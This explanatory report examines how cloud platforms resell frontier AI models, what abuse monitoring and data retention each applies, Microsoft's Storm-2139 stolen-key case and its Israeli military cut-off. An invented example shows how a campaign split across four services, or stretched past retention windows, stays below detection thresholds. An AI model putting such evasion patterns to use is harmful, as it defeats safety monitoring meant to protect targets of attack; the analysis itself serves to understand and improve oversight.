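# Cloud platforms as gatekeepers of frontier AI: safety oversight, government requests and what is disclosed

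## How frontier models are sold through cloud platforms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called model developers, train these models and set their safeguards. They include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A business that wants to build on a frontier model can buy access directly from the developer or through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing and also sells access to models. The three biggest cloud platforms are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

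Amazon (Bedrock), Google (Vertex AI) and Microsoft (Foundry) each have a managed model service, a cloud product that lets customers use a hosted model without running it themselves. Much of what these services sell is other companies' work. Although the platforms did not train those models, they may be able to spot misuse and can cut customers off. A government worried about a model can go to the platform as well as to the developer. A platform can also approach the government, as Amazon did in 2026 when it warned US officials about Anthropic's model Fable 5 before the model's shutdown in June.

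What a platform can see and do depends a great deal on the route a request takes, so it helps to follow one.

### One request, two routes

An insurance company that wants Claude to summarise claims letters can buy access directly from Anthropic by opening an account and accepting its terms. Anthropic decides how much to ask about the customer first, and for some models it asks a good deal. Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, is open only to organisations vetted through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

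Anthropic then issues the insurer a key, a secret string of characters that the insurer's software attaches to every request. The software sends a prompt, here an instruction plus the text of a letter, to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic checks the key, runs the prompt through the model and charges by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. It can also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or outputs. Anthropic sets its own policy on how long it keeps the prompt. It can revoke the key if the insurer breaks the terms, or withdraw the model from everyone if something is wrong with it.

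Even on this route, Claude runs on a cloud platform. Anthropic rents much of its computing and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. But the platform only supplies machines to Anthropic and has no dealings with the insurer. It could act against a misbehaving insurer only by taking machines away from Anthropic, which would disrupt service for thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

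If the insurer already keeps its records on AWS and switches on Claude in Bedrock, it has accepted AWS's terms for the account but still has a contract with Anthropic for the model. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which rests on a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic contracts directly with these customers and sets the prices, while the cloud platform collects payment. The press often calls the platforms "resellers", which is a little loose because a shop that buys and resells goods sets its own prices.

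The insurer's software sends its prompt to an AWS address, with AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials, and a copy of Claude on AWS's machines produces the answer. AWS may have made any checks on the insurer's identity years ago, when the insurer opened an account to store files. Anthropic has to rely largely on AWS's knowledge of who the customer is, unless it questions the customer itself before granting access.

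The prompt, too, is now on somebody else's premises. In a post for customers of GovCloud, its separate cloud regions for US government work, AWS promises that while a model is processing a request, nobody who operates the system, whether at AWS or at the model's developer, can access the prompt, the answer or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). The promise is strong but limited to human operators and the time of processing. It does not exclude automatic checks by software, and it leaves open what happens to any copy of the prompt that the customer or the platform stores afterwards. It is also marketing copy for government customers. Where the promise holds, it covers the developer's staff as well as the platform's, so Anthropic's staff cannot read the insurer's prompts while the model is processing them.

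The safeguards are also split between the model and separate software. The copy of Claude on AWS's machines keeps whatever caution Anthropic trained into it, because that training is in the weights. A safety classifier is a separate program, so AWS has to run Anthropic's classifier alongside the model, run one of its own, or do without. AWS also supplies a tool called Guardrails, which customers can use to filter content, remove personal data and block certain topics. An insurer might use it to stop its staff from pasting in medical details. Guardrails helps well-meaning customers, but it should not count as a check on customers who intend to misuse the model.

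Both AWS and Anthropic can stop the service on this route. AWS can suspend the insurer's whole account, in which case the insurer loses its stored records along with Claude, or it can drop the model from its catalogue. Anthropic can withdraw the model or end the insurer's right to use it. But AWS checks the credentials, so Anthropic needs AWS's help to shut out a single customer.

These arrangements vary by product. When Claude became available on Microsoft's Foundry in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft handled the account and billing. A customer judging by the invoice alone would have wrongly assumed that Microsoft was running the model.

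### Three kinds of hosting

Besides managed model services, cloud platforms rent out raw computing, meaning machines on which customers can install whatever they like. They also offer an intermediate service, in which the platform supplies ready-made tools for running a model but the customer picks the model, holds or copies its weights and can change how it behaves. People tend to say that a model is "on AWS" or "on Azure" in all three cases, though the platform's position is quite different in each.

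| | Raw computing | A model the customer controls | A managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Machines and storage | Tools for running a model of its choice | Answers from a developer's model |
| Who sets the safeguards | The customer | The customer, who can alter or remove them | The developer, with any filters the platform adds |
| What the platform can ordinarily see | The account, the payments, the amount of computing in use | The same, and often the name of the model | The same, plus the traffic to and from the model, within the limits of its privacy promises |
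| What the platform can stop | The machines or the account | The running copy or the account | One model, one customer's use of it, or the account |

Anthropic also buys raw computing from cloud platforms, on an enormous scale. A small firm buys the same kind of service when it rents a single machine and installs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. When a platform rents out raw computing, it knows that a machine is busy and could in principle switch it off, but it usually doesn't know what users ask the model. To find out, it would have to look inside a private system that customers pay it to keep private.

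Customers can use an open-weight model through a managed service or run it themselves. Meta's Llama models have open weights, and AWS lists them on Bedrock, its managed model service. When a customer calls Llama through Bedrock, every request passes through Amazon's software. If the customer instead downloads the same weights and runs them on a rented machine, requests no longer pass through that software, and the customer can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

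### Which models are on which clouds

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that customers of all three companies can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. OpenAI's models are available on Microsoft's Azure, which has offered them longer than any other outside platform, and now also on Amazon's Bedrock. AWS's GovCloud post lists the models available to government customers through Bedrock: Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and open-weight models, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and Amazon's own Nova. The list does not include Gemini, which Google sells on its own cloud alongside Claude.

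The platforms therefore sell their competitors' models, and mostly the same ones. A platform that lists a model family may not offer every version, or make it available to every customer. AWS tells its government customers to check separately which models are authorised for each level of sensitive data. A new or restricted model can easily be on sale from its developer but unavailable on a particular cloud in a particular region.

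### How much passes through the platforms

Until recently, outsiders could only guess at the size of this trade. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires for selling shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Hindustan Times' account of the filing, sales through cloud partners made up 11% of the company's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first six months of 2026. Reuters had earlier found the figures for 2024 and 2025 in the confidential draft. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's total revenue for each period, and multiplying these totals by the cloud percentages gives the dollar amounts.

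| Period | Total revenue | Share through cloud platforms | Through cloud platforms | All other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million | about $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million | about $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion | about $2.43 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion | about $8.5 billion |

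The rise from 11% to 48% in the share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud platforms is a fair measure of its growing reliance on them, but nearly all of that rise had happened by the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share barely changed while revenue grew very rapidly, so Anthropic's other sales grew about as fast as its sales through the platforms. Microsoft hardly affects the comparison with earlier years, because Anthropic only signed its cloud deal with Microsoft in November 2025.

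Customers who use Claude through a cloud platform pay for it on their regular cloud bill, alongside services such as storage. The platform collects the money, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in such fees on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025. At that average rate, Amazon would keep about $16 of every $100 a customer spent on Claude through Bedrock.

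Anthropic nevertheless books the whole $100 as revenue and records the $16 as a sales and marketing cost, because it considers itself the "principal" in the sale, the party that sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows established accounting practice. The dispute matters here mainly because it affects the 48% figure. Excluding the fees from the 2025 figures lowers the platforms' share of that year's revenue only modestly, from 47% to about 43%.

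The fee may have gone up since. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships reached $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $120 million a year earlier, and Hindustan Times attributes most of the jump to a $2.7 billion increase in fees to channel partners. If all of those fees had gone to the three clouds, they would have kept about 36 cents on the dollar. That is an upper limit, and the true rate could be well below it, because other companies are channel partners too. The partner fees now appear to exceed what Anthropic spends on serving its customers, which Tom's Hardware puts at $2.38 billion for the same six months.

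The platforms also collect payments from some of Anthropic's customers and hold the money before passing it on. Reuters reported that at the end of 2025 the platforms were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay involving the platforms could hurt its cash flow.

All of this describes one developer, and OpenAI's route to market could be quite different. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

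### What makes a platform a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper, in general use, is a company whose consent others need to reach a market or a technology. The European Union's Digital Markets Act uses the word more narrowly, for a formal status that carries legal duties. Cloud platforms are partly gatekeepers of frontier AI in the general sense, more so for some customers than for others.

If Amazon refused to sell Claude to the insurer, the insurer could open an account with Anthropic the same afternoon. A government agency would find this much harder. AWS offers agencies an environment, GovCloud, that already meets federal security standards and the rules on military exports, so an agency inherits those approvals. It can also add another model without a new procurement. An agency that lost access to GovCloud would have to do much of the approval and procurement work elsewhere, and in the meantime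 it might have no lawful way to use the model on sensitive data.

Anthropic relies on the cloud platforms to reach customers. It told investors that the platforms' sales networks give it a reach that would be difficult for any single organisation to replicate. It also depends on their computers, and describes moving its work to other providers as "costly, time-consuming". The relationship is further complicated because the platforms own Anthropic shares and have competing models of their own.

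AWS also draws strength from a feature it advertises as a benefit to customers. On Bedrock, they can switch from one company's model to another's by changing a single address in their software, so their work can continue if a model becomes unavailable. This is useful to customers, but it also means that a developer whose model became unavailable on Bedrock could lose its customers to another model there without any of them leaving Amazon.

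However, about half of Anthropic's revenue does not pass through the cloud marketplaces. A customer that one platform turns away can try the other two, and unless the platforms share information, the second may not know why the first refused. Open-weight models weaken the platforms' control even more. Once a developer has published the weights, a platform can refuse to host them but cannot recall existing copies. Anyone who is satisfied with such a model and has enough hardware can run it without a platform's consent.

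These workarounds are most effective when only one platform acts. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refused the same customer, whether by agreement or because a government required it, the customer could still buy from the developer. If all three acted against the developer, direct sales would offer much less protection, because Anthropic serves its direct customers largely on computing rented from the same companies.

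## How cloud platforms look for misuse of the models they host

In abuse monitoring, software or people check prompts, outputs and account behaviour for forbidden use. It covers how customers use a model, so it is separate from tests a platform runs on the model itself, such as Amazon's tests of Fable 5. All three cloud platforms monitor the models they host, but they differ in which records they keep, who can read them and which customers are exempt.

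A safety classifier can block a prompt as it arrives, without anyone keeping a copy. But a single request often reveals very little. A question about how a company's login system works could come from a student, a security engineer or a thief. Fifty such questions about the same company in one evening look much worse, but a platform can only detect that pattern if it keeps some record of earlier requests. Even then, it may misjudge the user's intent. AWS warns public-sector customers that the safety mechanisms on Bedrock can't tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts who review threats as part of their job.

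### What each platform keeps and who reads it

The table below compares the rules of three cloud platforms. AWS's rules come from *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 4, 2026. Microsoft's are those it published for "Azure Direct Models" (the models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's), as of May. Google Cloud's come from *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, as of November 23. Google's documentation now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

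| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure Direct Models | Google's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software scans | Inputs and outputs | Prompts and outputs, plus patterns of use | Prompts; also responses for the most capable models |
| What the platform stores | Nothing for most models; flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models; all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 | Prompts and outputs selected for human review | Flagged prompts for ordinary Gemini models; all traffic for the most capable outside models |
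| For how long | Up to 30 days | No published limit | Up to 90 days for ordinary Gemini models, 30 for the others |
| What staff may read | Flagged Fable traffic; suspected child abuse images | Flagged text, if automated review is not enough | Flagged prompts |
| Who can be exempt | Eligible customers; Anthropic decides for Claude | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Customers with a negotiated master agreement; for outside models, those the developer approves |
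| What the developer receives | No prompts or outputs | No prompts or outputs | Its tools can analyse logs of the most capable models |
| What happens to an offender | Questions by email, then suspension | A warning, then throttling or suspension | Questions, then suspension or termination |

AWS has changed its approach the most. On June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, AWS still described its monitoring as fully automated. It ran classifiers over inputs and outputs and used the scores to look for recurring behaviour, but stored none of the text. AWS still stores no text from customers using older Claude models, but it keeps all inputs and outputs for Fable 5 and 5.1. Its descriptions of human review for these two models don't quite match. Its abuse rules say staff may read traffic that a classifier has flagged, while *Data retention*, an AWS guide to Bedrock's settings,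 allows review "on any request".

Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of repeated abuse and select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. Usually an AI model reviews the sample first, without storing it. If a person needs to review the text, it goes into a separate regional store, and a Microsoft employee retrieves individual items after a manager approves access. Microsoft used to state a 30-day limit on this storage. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer, Simon (2025), noticed that the limit had disappeared from the company's privacy page. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied in the same forum thread that the limit still applied, which is some reassurance but weaker than a published rule.

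Google keeps text longest for its ordinary Gemini models, but it keeps only the prompts that its classifiers have flagged. It logs every prompt and response for outside models that it designates as "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. A customer's administrator has to accept an extra contract before anyone in a project can use these models. Google applies a less strict rule to a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon that has looser cybersecurity restrictions. It logs that traffic inside the customer's environment and exempts large customers from human review.

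Google also gives inconsistent accounts of where it stores the logs. In its monitoring rules, it promises to keep Advanced AI logs in the region the customer chose, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that logs for OpenAI's models are stored in the United States. A European bank would want to know which is correct before sending confidential data.

All three platforms say they contact a suspected offender before cutting off access, but an automatic block can come first. In May 2026 a start-up customer complained on Microsoft's forum that he could not deploy any model for several days after a single run. Varshney (2026), from Microsoft's external support staff, replied that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked his resource.

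### Why the largest customers get the least scrutiny

Businesses put contracts, medical records and unreleased source code into prompts. Many have promised their clients that no outsider will read this material, and some are legally required to ensure that. A cloud platform that reserved the right to read prompts would lose some of its most valuable customers, so each platform offers a way to opt out.

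For ordinary Gemini models, Google Cloud customers who accepted the standard online terms are subject to prompt logging, while those with a master agreement, a negotiated contract of the kind large organisations sign, are exempt by default. In August 2026, Google Cloud's rules also included a form that other customers could use to request an exemption, but the form was no longer there by November. Microsoft requires customers to apply for an exemption and accepts applications only from those its account teams manage or those in an eligible programme. Once it approves an exemption, it stops storing the customer's prompts for human review. Software may still scan them, and if it finds signs of severe abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to turn human review back on.

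The platforms have some reason to trust these customers, because they know who they are, have negotiated contracts with them and can sue if something goes wrong. But a reputable company can have a dishonest employee or have its credentials stolen. Microsoft has warned that without human review, its detection of abuse "may be less accurate". The difficulty extends beyond AI models, since Microsoft also could not see data that an Israeli military customer kept on its cloud.

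### Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic made 30-day retention of prompts and outputs a condition of using the model on any platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as state espionage or large extortion campaigns, only become visible when software can look across many requests. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider discards prompts and outputs after answering.

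On Bedrock, looking for misuse of Claude Fable 5 initially meant sending data to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they switched on a setting that passed their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, whose staff could review them. For all earlier models on Bedrock, this data had stayed with AWS. Three days after the arrangement began, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5, citing a US export control directive.

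By late July, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data would stay in AWS. AWS has since taken over the human review that Anthropic requires, and the old sharing setting keeps its name but no longer shares the data. This is better for customers who trust AWS and did not want another company holding their data. It also makes AWS staff responsible for reviewing suspected misuse of another company's model.

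Google Cloud's handling of retained data is less clear. According to Anthropic's July instructions, the data stays in Google Cloud. But Google's rules in both August and November required customers to let Google share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. This wording may be left over from launch, since it names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but none of their successors. However, Google updated the same rules in the autumn to add that model developers, as well as Google, use automated tools to analyse the logs. A customer could reasonably assume that Anthropic's software reads the data, but couldn't be sure whether the data leaves Google's cloud.

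Anthropic runs Claude itself on Microsoft's Foundry and also processes the data, so Anthropic's retention policy applies. A customer that already had zero data retention had to create a separate Azure subscription to use Fable 5.

Customers objected quickly. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock was valuable because it was neutral ground between businesses and model developers, and that the new rule removed that value. He complained that AWS had given security teams no warning. The setting went live in the same minute as the model, and the instructions for blocking it across an organisation were deep in the documentation. A German user wrote on Reddit that the requirement would be a "deal breaker". Another user, who handled health data, asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy contract that US law requires, because the existing one was with AWS.

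Microsoft, which itself sells Claude, was among the unhappy customers. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms.

In a concession on September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would let businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software would search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff would investigate. More than 100 customers helped design the system, including the largest US banks. Until it was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. AWS says its customers will have this exemption until December 31, 2026.

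The announcement came shortly after OpenAI unveiled Private Safety Processing, a way of monitoring frontier models without keeping customers' prompts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, took Anthropic's reversal as evidence that large customers can influence how developers design their safeguards. That seems right, but "drops" in the title is too strong. As of November 9, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, including the new Fable 5.2. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses the model, and its real-time classifiers apply whether or not anyone stores the data.

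The new system should work well against stolen credentials and rogue employees, since an honest customer will want to know about both. It seems much less useful against a dishonest customer, who would receive the alert. Anthropic therefore needs to choose carefully who qualifies.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

According to a court complaint it filed later, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to the Azure OpenAI service to produce content that broke its rules. It investigated and concluded that the keys had been stolen from paying customers. Checking account holders' identities more carefully would therefore not have exposed the group responsible.

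In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over the abuse of generative AI. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation and unsealed the case in January 2025. That February, Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, its in-house team for pursuing cybercriminals, gave a fuller account in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. Microsoft called the group Storm-2139. Some members built tools, others supplied them to paying users, and the users made forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

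Microsoft amended its complaint the same month to name four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations, and that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in several countries. Masada wrote that the seizure had disrupted the group and that some suspected members had emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, though this is Microsoft's own account. A civil suit can take down a website and name suspects publicly, but it can't send anyone to prison, and the four named developers were outside the United States.

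The case is good evidence for monitoring, because the prohibited content helped Microsoft discover the theft. It is also an argument against blanket exemptions from human review, because if a thief steals an exempt customer's key, the platform has to rely on its software or on the customer to notice. Customers that keep their own records may be able to help. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers store at least 30 days of logs.

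### An invented example: one campaign, four services

Microsoft could see Storm-2139's misuse because it took place on Microsoft's service. Suppose instead that a group makes 1,000 suspicious requests to the same model, all aimed at breaking into one power company's network. It sends 250 through each of the three cloud platforms and 250 through the developer's own service, using a different account on each. If every service flags an account only after more than 400 suspicious requests, none of them flags the group. The numbers and the rule are invented, and real systems weigh far more than a count.

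The campaign as a whole makes two and a half times as many requests as the limit allows, but none of the four services detects it because each account stops 150 requests short.

If the services pooled their records and recognised that the four accounts belonged to one group, they would flag the campaign at its 401st request. With the traffic spread evenly, each service would have handled only about 100 requests by then. Closing all four accounts at once would prevent the remaining 599 requests.

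The services would have to share records of accounts that still look acceptable, because they have flagged none, and most of those accounts belong to innocent people. If each of the four services has 10,000 honest accounts with at least one suspicious request, the pool contains 40,004 accounts, of which four belong to the attackers.

Pooling would also raise false alarms. A security firm testing its clients' defences might make 150 suspicious-looking requests on each of the three clouds. No single platform would flag the firm, but the pooled total of 450 would trigger a flag. To clear the firm, somebody might then have to read its prompts, which could describe weaknesses its clients have not yet fixed.

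The services could share only counts and scrambled account identifiers at first, and exchange the text of prompts only if a total looked alarming. That would keep the content of most prompts private, but it would still reveal which customers used which services, and it would fail if the group gave each service different details. Each service could instead lower its own limit to 200 and share nothing. All four would then catch the campaign, but only after about 800 requests in total, and they would also flag every honest account with between 201 and 400 requests.

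Retention limits can also prevent detection. If the same campaign ran at ten requests a day for 100 days, a pool that deleted everything after 30 days would never hold more than 300 of its requests, so the campaign would go undetected under this rule even with perfect sharing.

### What companies share today

The best-established channel is for child sexual abuse material. Amazon says Bedrock automatically detects known images, rejects them and reports the matches. The reports can go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports from many companies. This is much easier than detecting a cyberattack, because the software can compare an image with a list of known ones and there is usually no innocent explanation to investigate.

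For other misuse, the published rules mainly cover what a platform tells the model's developer. Before Fable 5, AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics (statistics about what its software had detected) with developers, but not prompts. Its November rules no longer mention the metrics and still prohibit sharing retained prompts and outputs. Developers cannot look at this data themselves either, because AWS gives them no access to the accounts in which it runs their models. Microsoft also keeps prompts to OpenAI's models on Azure from OpenAI.

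If the model in the invented campaign were Claude, Anthropic could see the 250 requests on its own service and another 250 on Foundry, where it operates Claude. Together they exceed 400, so Anthropic might catch the group without help from a cloud platform, provided that it connected the two accounts and that neither had zero retention. The tools that developers can run on Google's logs might add 250 more. Anthropic could not see the requests on Bedrock. If the model were one of OpenAI's, OpenAI could not see the requests on Azure either.

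None of the three platforms' monitoring rules provides for warning another platform about a suspicious customer. Companies can share warnings voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could help a company that had found a group like Storm-2139 warn the others. A continuous exchange of customer records would expose the split campaign, but the agreement falls far short of that.

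Anthropic's new system could make that kind of detection harder, depending on how it works. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but each business will be able to keep its logs in its own storage and under its own encryption keys. The company did not explain in its announcement how its software would compare different customers' logs.

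## Microsoft and the Israeli military unit: what a host could not see

In the Storm-2139 case, forbidden content helped Microsoft discover that thieves were using its customers' keys. Microsoft faced a harder problem in 2025, when the customer under suspicion was a government with a valid contract. Reporters alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military twice that year and found nothing wrong the first time.

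The dispute was mostly about stored files, not prompts to an AI model, but it is still a useful test of what a cloud platform can learn about a customer whose content it has promised not to read.

### The first review

On May 15, 2025, after press reports and protests by its staff, Microsoft (2025) published a statement on its work for Israel's defence ministry. The company confirmed that it sold the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. They also found no breach of Microsoft's terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the statement was unsigned.

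Microsoft also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. It could not see into the ministry's government cloud either, because other companies supplied it. Amazon and Google had won Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021. The review covered neither area, so its finding of "no evidence" applied to only part of what the ministry might have been doing with Microsoft's products.

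Microsoft also does not read customers' content in this type of investigation, even content on its own cloud. This limit turned out to be the more important one, but Microsoft did not mention it in May.

### What the reporters found

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure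 allowed it to store the calls of millions of people. Several sources gave the project's goal as "a million calls an hour".

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters converted this to about 200 million hours of audio, which is not a count of recordings. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

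Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped officers plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All of them were anonymous, and Microsoft has since published nothing that confirms or refutes either claim.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military said that legally supervised agreements governed its work with civilian companies and that it acted within international law. After publication it added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That appears to conflict with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

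It is less clear how much Microsoft's staff knew. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit daily from early 2022, and some had served in it. One intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell the executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the project was for, but that they could easily guess, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The leaked documents do not appear to state the project's ultimate purpose. Some employees probably worked out what the files were without opening them, but that would not prove that headquarters knew.

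### The second review and the cut-off

Microsoft opened a second review on August 15. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy, and promised to publish the factual findings. On September 25, 50 days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that observers widely took it to be Unit 8200.

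In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the investigators had read none of the ministry's content, only Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A platform that charges for storage has to know how much each customer uses and where, but it cannot tell from the bill whether the files are phone calls or payroll records. Emails between engineers and the customer might show this, but Smith did not describe what the emails contained.

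He also thanked the Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft has not said whether it could technically have read the files if it had been willing to break those commitments.

Privacy cannot fully explain why the first review missed the problem, because the evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own records. If the reporters' dates are right, the unit had been using Azure for years by May 2025, so much of that evidence probably existed already. But the first review was meant to find out whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, a very broad question to investigate through invoices and emails. The Guardian's article gave the second review a specific unit, type of file and country to investigate. Microsoft justified the second review by saying that the newspaper had raised "additional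 and precise allegations".

The terms of service let Microsoft act on that information without a court order or a request from another government. Microsoft did not publicly claim to have proved a breach, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. Some accounts were firmer than Microsoft's. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Ahram Online, said the review had "determined" that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard was closer to reasonable suspicion, and a company that refuses to read the files may not be able to meet a higher one.

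Microsoft kept most of the relationship. It still sold software, professional services and other cloud and AI services to the ministry, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The cut-off may not have harmed the unit much either. The legal analysis site Lawfare reports that unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that its operations were unaffected. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* quotes the defence ministry as saying it had acted to ensure there would be no harm. Israeli officials had good reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible, since the article appeared seven weeks before the cut-off. They were already worried about losing access in 2022, when Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders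 restricting cloud services to Israel.

### The fallout

Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, called the cut-off a positive step but complained that neither Google nor Amazon had replied in substance to its letters about the companies' human rights commitments.

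No Azure for Apartheid, which Microsoft employees founded in 2024, wants the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025, a month before the cut-off. In December, as The National (2026) reported, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked.

According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Microsoft then sent a team from headquarters to Israel in spring 2026 to find out whether managers at its subsidiary there had been open about how the defence ministry, including units other than 8200, used its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left at the end of May, as did several managers in its governance department. In its announcement, quoted in The National (2026), Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth under Haimovich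 and said that he was "stepping down". Globes relied largely on unnamed sources. In Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, company sources denied Globes' report that Microsoft France would run the Israeli office for the time being.

No Azure for Apartheid saw the departure as an attempt to blame one man. In a statement published in Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech to Spy*, the group claimed that Haimovich had worked closely with Nadella and that Microsoft was still supplying the military.

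If Globes is right about the subsidiary, some Microsoft employees knew things that headquarters could not see. Security clearances may partly explain this, since an employee who holds one may be legally barred from telling a manager abroad about a customer's work. Microsoft has not given this explanation, but in June 2026 it promised to review how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the investigators also asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties.

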